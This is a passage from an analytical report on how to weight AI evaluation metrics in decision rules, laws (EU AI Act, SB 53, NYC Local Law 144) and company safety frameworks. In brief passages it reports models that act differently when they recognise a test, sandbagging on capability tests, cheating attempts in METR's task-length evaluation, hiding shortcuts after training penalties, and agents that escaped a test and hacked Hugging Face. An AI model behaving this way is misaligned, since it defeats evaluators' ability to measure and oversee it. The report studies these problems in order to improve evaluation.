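| 40% or 90%, with 90% four times as likely | Release (+0.255B) | Hold back | Hold back |

In the second row, the worst regret from releasing falls to 0.345B, less than the 0.555B from holding back, so minimax regret favors releasing. The third row differs from the first only in its probabilities, which neither the worst-case rule nor minimax regret uses, so each gives the same answer in both rows. With two options and two equally likely catch rates, expected value and minimax regret always agree, because both depend only on whether the possible gain is larger than the possible loss.

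### The case for and against each rule

Expected value uses everything the evaluator knows, including which possibilities are more likely. If the probabilities are right, it gives the best average result over many decisions. But the probabilities may have no basis. In the example, releasing is the better choice if the chance of a 90% catch rate is above 63%, but there may be no evidence on whether that chance is 50% or 70%. Dominitz and Manski make the same objection to statistical methods that require researchers to choose probabilities for missing data.

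Making many decisions also protects an evaluator less than it seems to, because luck with individual candidates tends to average out but an error in the catch rate affects all of them. If the rate is really 40%, an evaluator who releases the systems that pass can expect to lose 94.5B over 100 candidates. The expected-value calculation already includes this possibility, but an organisation that could not survive the loss should count the harm as more than 30 times the benefit.

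The worst-case rule needs only a list of possibilities, and it shows the evaluator the most they can lose. It makes sense for irreparable harm. Critics object that it blocks everything. In the example, holding back has a value of zero in every case, so a single possible catch rate below 71.5% is enough to prevent release, however unlikely it is and however large the possible gain. A sceptic can nearly always imagine an unsafe system that would pass.

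That objection succeeds against an evaluator who lists every imaginable case, but it is weaker if each case needs some evidence behind it. Suppose the evaluator tried the test on nine systems known to be unsafe, and it caught all nine. The lower 95% confidence limit for the catch rate is then 71.7%, just above the break-even point, so the worst-case rule would permit release. This holds only if the nine resemble future unsafe systems. Holding back can also do harm. A hospital that rejects a diagnostic system keeps its present methods, and if their error rate is also uncertain, both options have a bad worst case.

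Minimax regret treats a missed benefit as a loss, so it doesn't automatically favour holding back. Like the worst-case rule, it needs no probabilities, but it uses only the ends of the range. An evaluator who lowers the bottom of the range from 60% to 40% as a precaution, without new evidence, changes the decision from releasing to holding back.

Minimax regret is also odd in that an option the evaluator would never choose can change the decision. In the second row of the table, the evaluator releases. Suppose they could also switch to a new test aimed at faults the old one may miss, which would gain 0.25B if the old test catches 60% of unsafe systems and lose 0.1B if it catches 90%. The new test has a worst regret of 0.655B, the largest of the three options. But including it raises the worst regret from releasing to 0.595B, because releasing is now compared with a gain of 0.25B at the 60%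 catch rate. Holding back still has a worst regret of 0.555B, so the evaluator now holds back. Anyone using this rule should therefore decide which options are realistic before calculating regrets.

### Releasing part of the way

So far the evaluator has had to release every system that passes or none. If they can release some of them, minimax regret favours releasing only a fraction. With possible catch rates of 40% and 90%, releasing a random 37% of the passing systems gives a regret of 0.35B at either rate, compared with a worst case of 0.555B for holding everything back. If benefit and harm grow in proportion to the number of users, releasing every passing system to 37% of users has the same effect.

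Economists have studied a related problem in which the decision-maker has a noisy estimate of an effect and doubts that it matches the true effect. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes Stoye's 2012 solution. If the possible mismatch is small compared with the noise, a decision-maker using minimax regret follows the estimate as if there were no mismatch. If it is larger, they hedge by randomising, and if it is severe, they ignore the data. *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (2026) also stresses that the best response to a small doubt about the model is to ignore the doubt completely.

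A team needs to hedge when the possible mismatch between metric and goal exceeds √(π/2), or about 1.25, standard errors. If its benchmark lead has a standard error of 2 points, it can ignore a possible mismatch of up to 2.5 points. Running nine times as many questions lowers the standard error to 0.67 points and the limit to 0.84. The team then needs to hedge against a possible mismatch of 2 points, because it is no longer small relative to the noise.

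A regulator would struggle to defend a lottery over which systems to allow. A partial release to randomly chosen users is easier to justify, but it doesn't remove the risk. If the catch rate is 40%, releasing 37% of the passing systems still loses 0.35B per candidate on average.

### What it is worth to find out

The evaluator can also delay the decision and investigate the catch rate. The value of information is how much the evaluator can expect this to improve the decision. If 40% and 90% are equally likely, an evaluator without further information holds back and gets zero. One who learns the true rate first releases only when it is 90%, which happens half the time, and gains 0.555B in that case. The information is therefore worth about 0.28B per candidate. For 20 candidates, investigating is worthwhile if the effort and any delay together lose less than about 5.6B.

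A real study would measure the catch rate imperfectly. Suppose the evaluator tries the test on ten systems known to be unsafe, and uses it to clear future candidates for release only if it catches at least eight of the ten. The test meets this threshold 93% of the time if its true catch rate is 90%, and 1% of the time if it is 40%. The study is worth about 0.25B per candidate, nearly as much as knowing the rate for certain.

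Most of that value depends on what the ten systems are like. If their faults are ones the test's designers already knew about, the test may catch nine of the ten whatever its catch rate for other faults. The study then provides no information, and an evaluator who believes it will release systems at an expected loss of 0.195B per candidate. A measurement is worth making only if its result depends on which possibility is true and could change the decision. If the possible catch rates were 75% and 90%, for instance, releasing would be right in both cases, and even a perfect study would have no value.

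It also matters whether the uncertainty comes from noise in the measurement or doubt about what the metric means. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairness audit that tracks the highest and lowest values consistent with the answers so far, then chooses the questions likely to narrow that range the most. In one experiment, the audit needed 144 queries to estimate, to within 0.02, how much better a hate-speech detector worked for some groups of people than for others, while ordinary sampling needed 5,956. The UK institute AISI has a tool, optstop, that stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. Both can save a lot of money when noise is the obstacle, but neither would show whether a model behaves the same way outside the test.

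When a model can recognise tests, the useful evidence comes from comparing how it behaves when it recognises one and when it doesn't. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity during a test, which made it behave as it did with real users. An outside evaluator can do this only with access to the model's internals, so that access may be more useful to a regulator than a larger set of questions.

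### Averages, floors and the weakest link

Most decisions involve several metrics, and an average can hide serious doubt about one of them. In *Position*, Gilda and Gilda (2026) use the term "trust inflation" for an overall score that inspires more confidence than its weakest part deserves. In their example, a model scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factual accuracy, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence. The average is a respectable 0.79, even though the model often gets its facts wrong.

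An evaluator could judge a system by its lowest score (the weakest-link rule) or set a floor, which is a minimum score on one metric that high scores on others can't offset. The table compares their model, system A, with two invented ones.

| System | Reasoning | Factual accuracy | Fluency | Coherence | Average | Lowest score | Floor of 0.60 on factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
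| A | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.41 | Fails |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Passes |
| C | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.65 | Passes |

Averaging ranks A above B, which is a mistake if users need accurate facts. The weakest-link rule ranks B above C, although C is much better on three of the four metrics and only slightly worse on coherence. Using the floor to exclude A and the average to choose between B and C avoids both problems.

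Gilda and Gilda suggest deciding whether to average scores by checking whether one quality depends on another. A coherent account of something false is still wrong, so high coherence can't compensate for low factual accuracy, and help with a crime isn't good help. Averaging is more reasonable for qualities that can fail separately, such as a model's performance in English and in Spanish, though someone who speaks only Spanish will care about only one of the two scores.

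They anticipate the objection that the weakest-link rule is too conservative because it gives a model no credit for excelling on nine metrics out of ten. They respond with a scale of pessimism, where 0.5 gives the plain average and 1 gives the lowest score. A setting of 0.75, halfway between the two, can give system A a score of 0.60. They recommend using the lowest score for safety-critical decisions, but mainly want evaluators to state which setting they used. Readers can then see which setting was chosen, though the scale doesn't determine which one is right.

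They also compared the two rules on HELM Lite, a public leaderboard with 54 models and ten tasks. The top five models by average score and the top five by lowest score did not overlap. The full rankings agreed fairly closely (correlation 0.89), so the choice of rule seems to matter most for the top models.

This is weaker evidence against averaging than it looks, because the tasks use different scales. Gilda and Gilda give translation, with a score of 0.26, as an example of a weakest link on this leaderboard. The translation metric, BLEU, measures how much of the wording matches a reference translation, and even good translations score far below 1. The ranking by lowest score may therefore mostly reflect translation scores.

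The weakest-link rule can also be too optimistic. If a job has four steps that each succeed 90% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole job succeeds only 66% of the time. Multiplying the four rates gives this figure, while taking the lowest gives 90%. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) compares several rules in a model where each audit gets a grade from 0 to 3 on three aspects. The lowest grade had a correlation of 0.86 with the average share of faults an audit would find, compared with 0.78 for the average grade and 0.88 for the product. For the kind of fault the audit was worst at finding, the three correlations were almost equal, at 0.69, 0.68 and 0.71. Averages tended to overstate how much assurance an audit gave, but the lowest grade was not clearly the best replacement.

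Evaluators need to treat several pieces of evidence for the same claim differently from several requirements that a system must meet. Gilda and Gilda would cap the reliability of language model ratings at 0.70, of controlled human studies at 0.95, and of a mixture of the two at 0.70. An evaluator with a good human study would then have to trust it less after adding language model ratings, which gives evaluators a reason to collect less evidence.

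The weakest-link rule can miss whether two audits make the same errors, as the release example shows. With a single audit that catches 70% of unsafe systems, releasing those that pass loses 0.045B per candidate. Suppose the evaluator adds a second audit with the same accuracy and releases only systems that pass both. If the audits make independent errors, together they catch 91% of unsafe systems, and releasing gains 0.54B even though they reject more safe systems. If the second audit misses exactly the same unsafe systems as the first but rejects some additional safe ones, releasing loses 0.09B. The weakest-link rule would give the pair a catch rate of 70% in both cases. Two judges from the same model family are probably closer to the second case, so evaluators should check whether audits miss the same faults before counting them as separate evidence.

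Noise is a further problem, because the lowest of many scores is usually low partly by bad luck, the reverse of the optimiser's curse. If a system's true score is 80 on each of ten tests and every measurement has a standard error of 3 points, its lowest measured score will average about 75.4, so it would look worse than an equally good system that took fewer tests. With a floor of 75 on each test, it would fail at least one of the ten about 39% of the time, compared with 5% for a single test. Retesting systems that narrowly miss a floor reduces these false failures. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) adds that standard formulas for the uncertainty of a lowest score become unreliable when two metrics are nearly tied for lowest.

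Limiting the rule to metrics that matter for the decision also helps. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) scores records of AI agents' decisions on eight properties. It reports all eight scores but takes the lowest only from the properties that a particular claim depends on. By the same reasoning, a buyer of a coding assistant could ignore a poor translation score but not a poor security score.

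Setting a floor requires agreement on both what to measure and the minimum acceptable score. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, under which a given risk score should indicate the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. The tool could therefore have failed a floor based on the first standard and passed one based on the second.

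Vadlamani and colleagues propose that auditors estimate the risk that a system breaks a requirement, instead of comparing a single score with a limit. How certain the auditor must be depends on the decision rule. Suppose a regulator sets a floor of 71.5% on the catch rate in the release example, and the evidence supports anything from 60% to 90%. The system fails if the whole range must be above the floor, as it would under the worst-case rule, but passes if only the mean of 75% must be above it, as it would under expected value.

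## Metrics written into company policies and law

Laws and company policies rarely give a metric a numerical weight, so readers have to infer the weight from what a result triggers and how hard that result is to set aside. Crossing a threshold may trigger a duty or create a presumption that holds until someone disproves it. The metric may also be a minimum requirement or one factor among several. Whether the weight is sensible depends on the rule's goal and on the evidence that the metric tracks that goal.

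### The presumption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate and secure those models and to report serious incidents. The goal is to identify models with high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51, as it stood on 27 July 2026, uses training compute as a proxy, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic).

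A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ threshold, while using 17 trillion tokens raises the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵. The two models would probably be about equally dangerous, so a rule that banned one and ignored the other would be hard to defend.

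The Act takes a milder approach. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to exceed the threshold. A developer can then argue that its model won't be among the most advanced, using actual or forecast benchmark scores and details such as the model's size and training data. The developer must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

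A developer can't rebut a powerful model's classification as having systemic risk by showing that its safeguards make it refuse every dangerous request. The classification depends on what the model could do, and safeguards are considered at the next stage. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria such as its capabilities and reach. The threshold therefore determines who has to produce evidence first, and better evidence can override it in either direction.

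The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all. In explaining that choice, it calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". A model trained only to play chess could use 10²⁴ operations and still not be general-purpose.

The link has weakened further since the 10²⁵ figure was set in 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that each year developers need about a sixth as much compute to reach the same capability, which is a 216-fold reduction over three years. At that rate, a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁵ operations in late 2023 would now need about 4.6 × 10²², which is below even the threshold for counting as general-purpose. Any error in the yearly rate compounds over three years, however. If the true reduction were fourfold a year, the figure would be about 1.6 × 10²³.

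Whether the threshold is now too high or too low depends on the goal. It is too high to catch every model that would have seemed dangerous in 2023, since many of those could now fall below it. But the Act's goal is relative, and the Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time. The threshold is too low for that goal because, as training runs grow, more models that are far behind the most advanced ones will exceed 10²⁵.

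Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have crossed the Act's compute threshold by the end of 2028. They also considered a moving threshold, which would capture any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, or about 15 models a year. A moving threshold fits the Act's definition better, but a developer would have to know how much compute its rivals had used, and companies seldom publish that information.

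Epoch AI points out that a regulator with a fixed threshold must either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. The Act provides for the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. A package of amendments in 2026 delayed other parts of the Act, but the National Law Review notes that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. Until the threshold changes, classification errors have to be corrected one model at a time through the rebuttal procedure.

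### The definition in California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish a report with each release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law is meant to produce evidence that later policy can use. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes broadly similar laws in New York and Illinois.

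SB 53's duties are lighter than the EU's, but its compute threshold matters more because it is part of a definition. A developer can't avoid the duties by showing that a large model is harmless, and the state can't extend them to a small model it considers worrying. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definition, but changing it requires a new law.

That rigidity matters more now that Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, reports this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and adds that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have usually been too high.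 backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that an Anthropic co-founder clarified that the figures include training after the main run, so they seem to cover roughly the same compute that California's rules do.

On a plain reading, most of those models are not frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic probably still has duties as a company because, as a reply to backslashN points out, its statement allows that its largest models may have crossed the threshold. It may also voluntarily publish the same reports for its smaller models. But a duty that covers a company's largest model and misses others near the frontier is a poor match for a law about frontier risks. The statement doesn't show whether any of the models also fell below the EU's threshold.

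Anthropic is the only source for its compute figures, but METR, an outside group, spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data in 2026 and reached a similar view of what drives its progress. AP reports that METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the reason Anthropic's progress had sped up.

SB 53 also uses a proxy for the seriousness of an incident. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state found the incident below the law's reporting threshold. Injury is a sensible measure of severity, but near misses are more common and could give a regulator earlier warning. *OpenAI asks California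 to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen a law it had opposed.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Training compute can still be useful to regulators. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using it to detect models that may be risky and deserve a closer look, and for basing the choice of safeguards on evaluations and risk assessments. It also recommends that regulators update the thresholds and add other metrics as the technology changes.

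The main advantage of training compute as a metric is that developers know the approximate total before they start, because they plan large training runs and reserve the chips well in advance. A benchmark score comes after training, when the model exists and its developer may already be using it internally. A regulator who wants to check security before anyone can steal the model needs a metric that is available earlier.

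Compute is also hard to fake. Under these laws a developer gains by coming in low, whereas the usual worry about a metric is that developers will inflate it. A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities could be easy to get, because the tester may not try hard to bring out what the model can do, or the model may perform below its ability. To hide a large training run, a developer would have to hide thousands of chips, the electricity they used and the bills for both. However, a developer can honestly stay under the threshold by finding a more efficient method, which is the kind of progress Kaplan describes.

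Errors at this stage are usually tolerable. If missing a dangerous model does 50 times as much harm as scrutinising a harmless one, scrutiny is worthwhile above about a 2% chance of danger, by the same break-even arithmetic as for a release. The filter should catch many harmless models, so it makes sense to set the threshold low and make exemptions easy. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, and the EU can partly remedy it by designating smaller models, a power California lacks.

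Kaplan was responding to a different proposal, from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki had suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss reflects better algorithms for the first stage, but not the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later.

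According to Kaplan's figures in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. The test settings varied, so small differences in the index may mean little. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Anthropic would combine tests of the finished model's capabilities with measures of its ability to evade monitoring and of how much of the work of building new models is done by AI.

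California may eventually regulate that last quantity through a different measure of compute. In November 2026, a panel of experts convened by the governor recommended that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and that the state be able to limit the use of AI to design AI. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists these among many proposals, and Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of them is law yet. This measure may track its goal more closely than training compute does, since Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But a limit would give companies a reason to classify automated research as something else.

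### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that names dangerous capabilities and describes what the company will do when a model reaches them. The goal is to have safeguards in place before a model can help cause a catastrophe. Building a weapon to see whether a model helps would be unsafe, so the companies use proxy tests that they can run safely.

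| Framework | Example of a dangerous capability | What reaching it sets off | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | Dramatically speeding up AI research | A case that the risk is acceptable, or stronger safeguards | Chief executive and a designated safety officer |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Helping a novice make a known biological weapon | Safeguards before release | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
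| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Substantial help with severe cyberattacks | A safety review and a plan for safeguards | Internal governance councils |

For biological weapons, the tests include questions about laboratory methods and trials in which people with little training write a plan with or without the model's help. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, plans by people using the model scored 63% on average, about two and a half times the 25% average for people who had only the internet. Estimating the risk from this result requires a judgment about how many people who write a better plan could carry it out, which the trial can't measure.

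Anthropic could not tell whether Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, so it applied the stronger protections as a precaution. Two months later, OpenAI did much the same with its ChatGPT agent, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe biological harm. Both companies responded to an unclear result as they would have to a clear failure. This is close to the worst-case rule, and it was workable because the companies could add safeguards and still release the product. If the rule required a company to halt a model's development, following it would cost far more, and the company would have more reason to read unclear evidence in its own favour.

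Google DeepMind leaves a safety margin by setting an alert threshold below the dangerous level. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, which the company took to mean that a version released within months might reach the dangerous level. The right margin depends on how much a model can improve between rounds of tests. If progress doubles in speed and the testing schedule stays the same, the margin has to double too.

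The most contested threshold currently is Anthropic's for AI research. A 2024 version of its policy quantified "dramatic acceleration" as two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, made in one year. In 2026, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and judged that AI probably caused most of the increase. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks from reading the report and the policy that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

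Cotra may be right, but the measurements don't settle it, because the interval runs from 1.3 to 3 and the true figure could be below or above a doubling. METR also compared recent progress with 2024 and 2025, whereas the 2024 policy used an earlier baseline. AI's share of the increase matters too. If the rate doubled and AI accounted for 60% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.6 times the old rate. The figures also come from well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and AP reports METR's caution that messier work may not have sped up as much.

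Anthropic decides whether it has crossed its own threshold, and much of the evidence is private. METR noted in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report that the section on automated research relied substantially on evidence outsiders can't see, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic also removed parts of METR's later report before publication. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster, and promised the company's own analysis of where it stands against its policy.

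Companies can also change how much a threshold binds them by rewriting the policy. Anthropic's February 2026 revision dropped an earlier promise to hold back models whenever its safeguards lagged behind. It relies more on published risk reports, in which a test result is one factor in an argument. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says publicly that it is doing so. This flexibility is useful because tests go out of date and one company's restraint may achieve little if others carry on. But a threshold binds a company less than its wording suggests if the company can reinterpret or suspend it.

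There is little direct evidence on how well these tests predict harm, because the harms are rare and the companies are trying to prevent them. OpenAI has some evidence for its alignment tests, which are separate from its capability thresholds. *How we measure alignment* reports that models that respected warnings more in tests also tended to respect them more in real use. Yet models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what most people would have guessed. The scores were useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave after release.

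### The ratio in New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 aims to prevent discrimination by software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Since 2023, employers that use such software must have had it independently audited within the past year and must publish a summary of the audit. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75.

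The city requires the audit but sets no minimum ratio. Under this law, an employer could publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.30, and keep using the tool. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, so the ratio may matter a great deal if a rejected candidate sues. People often compare it with 0.8, the threshold in the "four-fifths rule" from the 1978 federal guidelines, which generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. An employer could answer that evidence by showing that the selection method was related to the job.

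Neither a published ratio nor the four-fifths line takes proper account of the number of applicants.

| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% and 30% | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 4,000 | 40% and 30% | 0.75 | 9.4 |
| 4,000 | 40% and 34% | 0.85 | 5.6 |

The gap in the first row could easily be chance. With only 40 applicants in each group, a tool that treated both groups identically and selected 40% of each on average would still produce a ratio below 0.8 about 40% of the time. The tool in the last row meets the four-fifths standard even though the difference between the groups' selection rates is almost certainly real.

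The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts passes or rejections. A tool that passes 95% of one group and 85% of another has an impact ratio of 0.89, which looks like a small gap, but it rejects the second group three times as often as the first.

The ratio leaves out whether the candidates were qualified. With enough applicants, a tool that picked people at random would score close to 1, and so would one that chose the best men and the weakest women at the same rate. A low ratio may reflect a biased tool or a real difference in relevant experience, and the ratio alone doesn't show which. It also leaves out people who didn't apply because the job advertisement put them off, and anything a manager does after the software produces its list. The required audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability.

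The law's weakest point may be how it determines who has to calculate the ratio. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) found audit reports from only 18 of the 391 employers it checked. The others may not have used a covered tool, or may have decided that theirs didn't count, and an outsider can't tell which.

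## Checking and revising the weights in use

New York's hiring law requires employers to repeat the audit every year, but each audit calculates the same ratio without testing whether a higher ratio goes with less discrimination. Every weight depends on a similar prediction, that a better score goes with more progress toward the goal. That prediction can be right when an evaluator sets the weight and wrong two years later, because developers have worked to raise the score or the systems have changed.

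### A routine for checking

An evaluator can start by writing down how much progress toward the goal they expect from a given change in the score. Suppose a company weights a coding benchmark on the prediction that a 10-point gain will raise the share of AI-written code its reviewers accept by 5 percentage points. It keeps measuring acceptance directly, on 400 pieces of code from each new model, and after every release it compares the acceptance rate with the benchmark score.

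If reviewers accept about half the code, the measured difference in acceptance between two models has a standard error of 3.5 points. One release that raises the benchmark by 10 points is therefore a poor test. Even if the predicted 5-point rise in acceptance is right, measured acceptance will fail to rise about 8% of the time. After several releases have raised the benchmark by 30 points, acceptance should be up by 15 points, and a rise of only 4 would be three standard errors short. The company should therefore compare each new model with the model the company started with, as well as with the previous one.

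Acceptance has then risen by 0.13 points for each point gained on the benchmark, compared with a predicted 0.5. If the company thought its prediction could easily be wrong by 0.2, the shrinkage formula gives a new estimate of 0.23, and the weight should fall by a little more than half.

The company should decide what will trigger such a cut before it sees the results. In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) point out that AI labs have little reason to retire a benchmark that makes their models look good, and that a benchmark's creators may want to protect their earlier work. They recommend writing a retirement plan when creating the benchmark. They also list seven grounds for retirement, including leaked answers, wrong answer keys and tasks that no longer matter. Removing the affected items may be enough to deal with leaks, but a benchmark built on a false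 assumption usually has to be retired entirely.

San Joaquin and colleagues set no thresholds. The company might halve the weight if acceptance falls at least two standard errors below the prediction, and retire the metric if a fresh sample confirms the shortfall. The fresh sample matters because even when the prediction is correct, acceptance will fall that far below it by chance about 2% of the time. Over 12 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in four.

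### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What it suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises but direct checks don't | Developers are improving something other than the goal, or the direct checks are too noisy | More direct checks, especially of high-scoring cases |
| Gains vanish on fresh items | Models have seen the old items or practised for them | The same models on old and new items of equal difficulty |
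| Scores bunch near a ceiling | The test is too easy, or the remaining items are faulty | The items that most models fail |
| Related metrics stop moving together | One of them now measures something else | Single items and transcripts |

None of these signs is conclusive. For example, scores fell on the new ImageNet photographs because those photographs were slightly harder. A score can also improve because training has made the metric less reliable, as when Google's penalty led a model to mention fewer of its shortcuts.

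Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied the ceiling problem in 60 benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest achievable score, and stagnant if the scores are indistinguishable but still far from that maximum. Nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated, and older ones were more likely to be. A stagnant benchmark may become useful again when models improve.

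The saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the noise in that gap. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, it uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. This substitution makes the index a poor trigger for retiring a benchmark. With 500 questions and scores of 80% and 76%, the index is 0.90, which is classed as very high saturation. With the actual number of questions, it would be 0.10, which is low. Switching between the two versions barely changed the order of the 60 benchmarks, but only 18% of them stayed in the same class.

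Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* describes a case in which versions of one metric gave very different results. In June 2026, METR estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. All three would have been the same for a model that never cheated.

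### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to repair the original SWE-bench, whose tests rejected some correct fixes. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting the score, and advised other developers to stop too.

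The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem didn't specify, such as a particular name for a function. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the problem didn't describe, as when the tests for one problem covered three bugs and its description mentioned only one.

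The 59.4% applies only to these hard problems, so it comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible for a model that hadn't seen the answers, and the other 418 were sound, such a model could score at most 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time.

OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the whole six-month rise, though earlier models may have solved some of them too.

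OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem's wording. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given them away, so another model checked whether this had happened in the strongest cases. The post shows that answers had leaked but not how much this raised scores, because it doesn't say how many of the 500 problems each model had seen.

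*BenchChecker* (2026) reports that excluding the problems it judged contaminated cut the top ten scores by up to 11.8%, or about 9 points for a model that scores 79%. On problems that would take a person one to four hours, all ten scores fell by more than 20%. Part of the drop may have occurred because the excluded problems were easier anyway. Leaked answers raise scores and overly strict tests lower them, so an evaluator can't correct a score by subtracting a fixed amount.

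### What an evaluator could have noticed, and when

The problems and their fixes were public from the start, so an evaluator could have planned in August 2024 to also test models on newer problems. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites two early warnings. Aleithan and colleagues found in 2024 that the solution was already in the problem's text or comments for about a third of successful fixes. Liang and colleagues found in 2025 that models could recall file paths from their training data up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for outside files.

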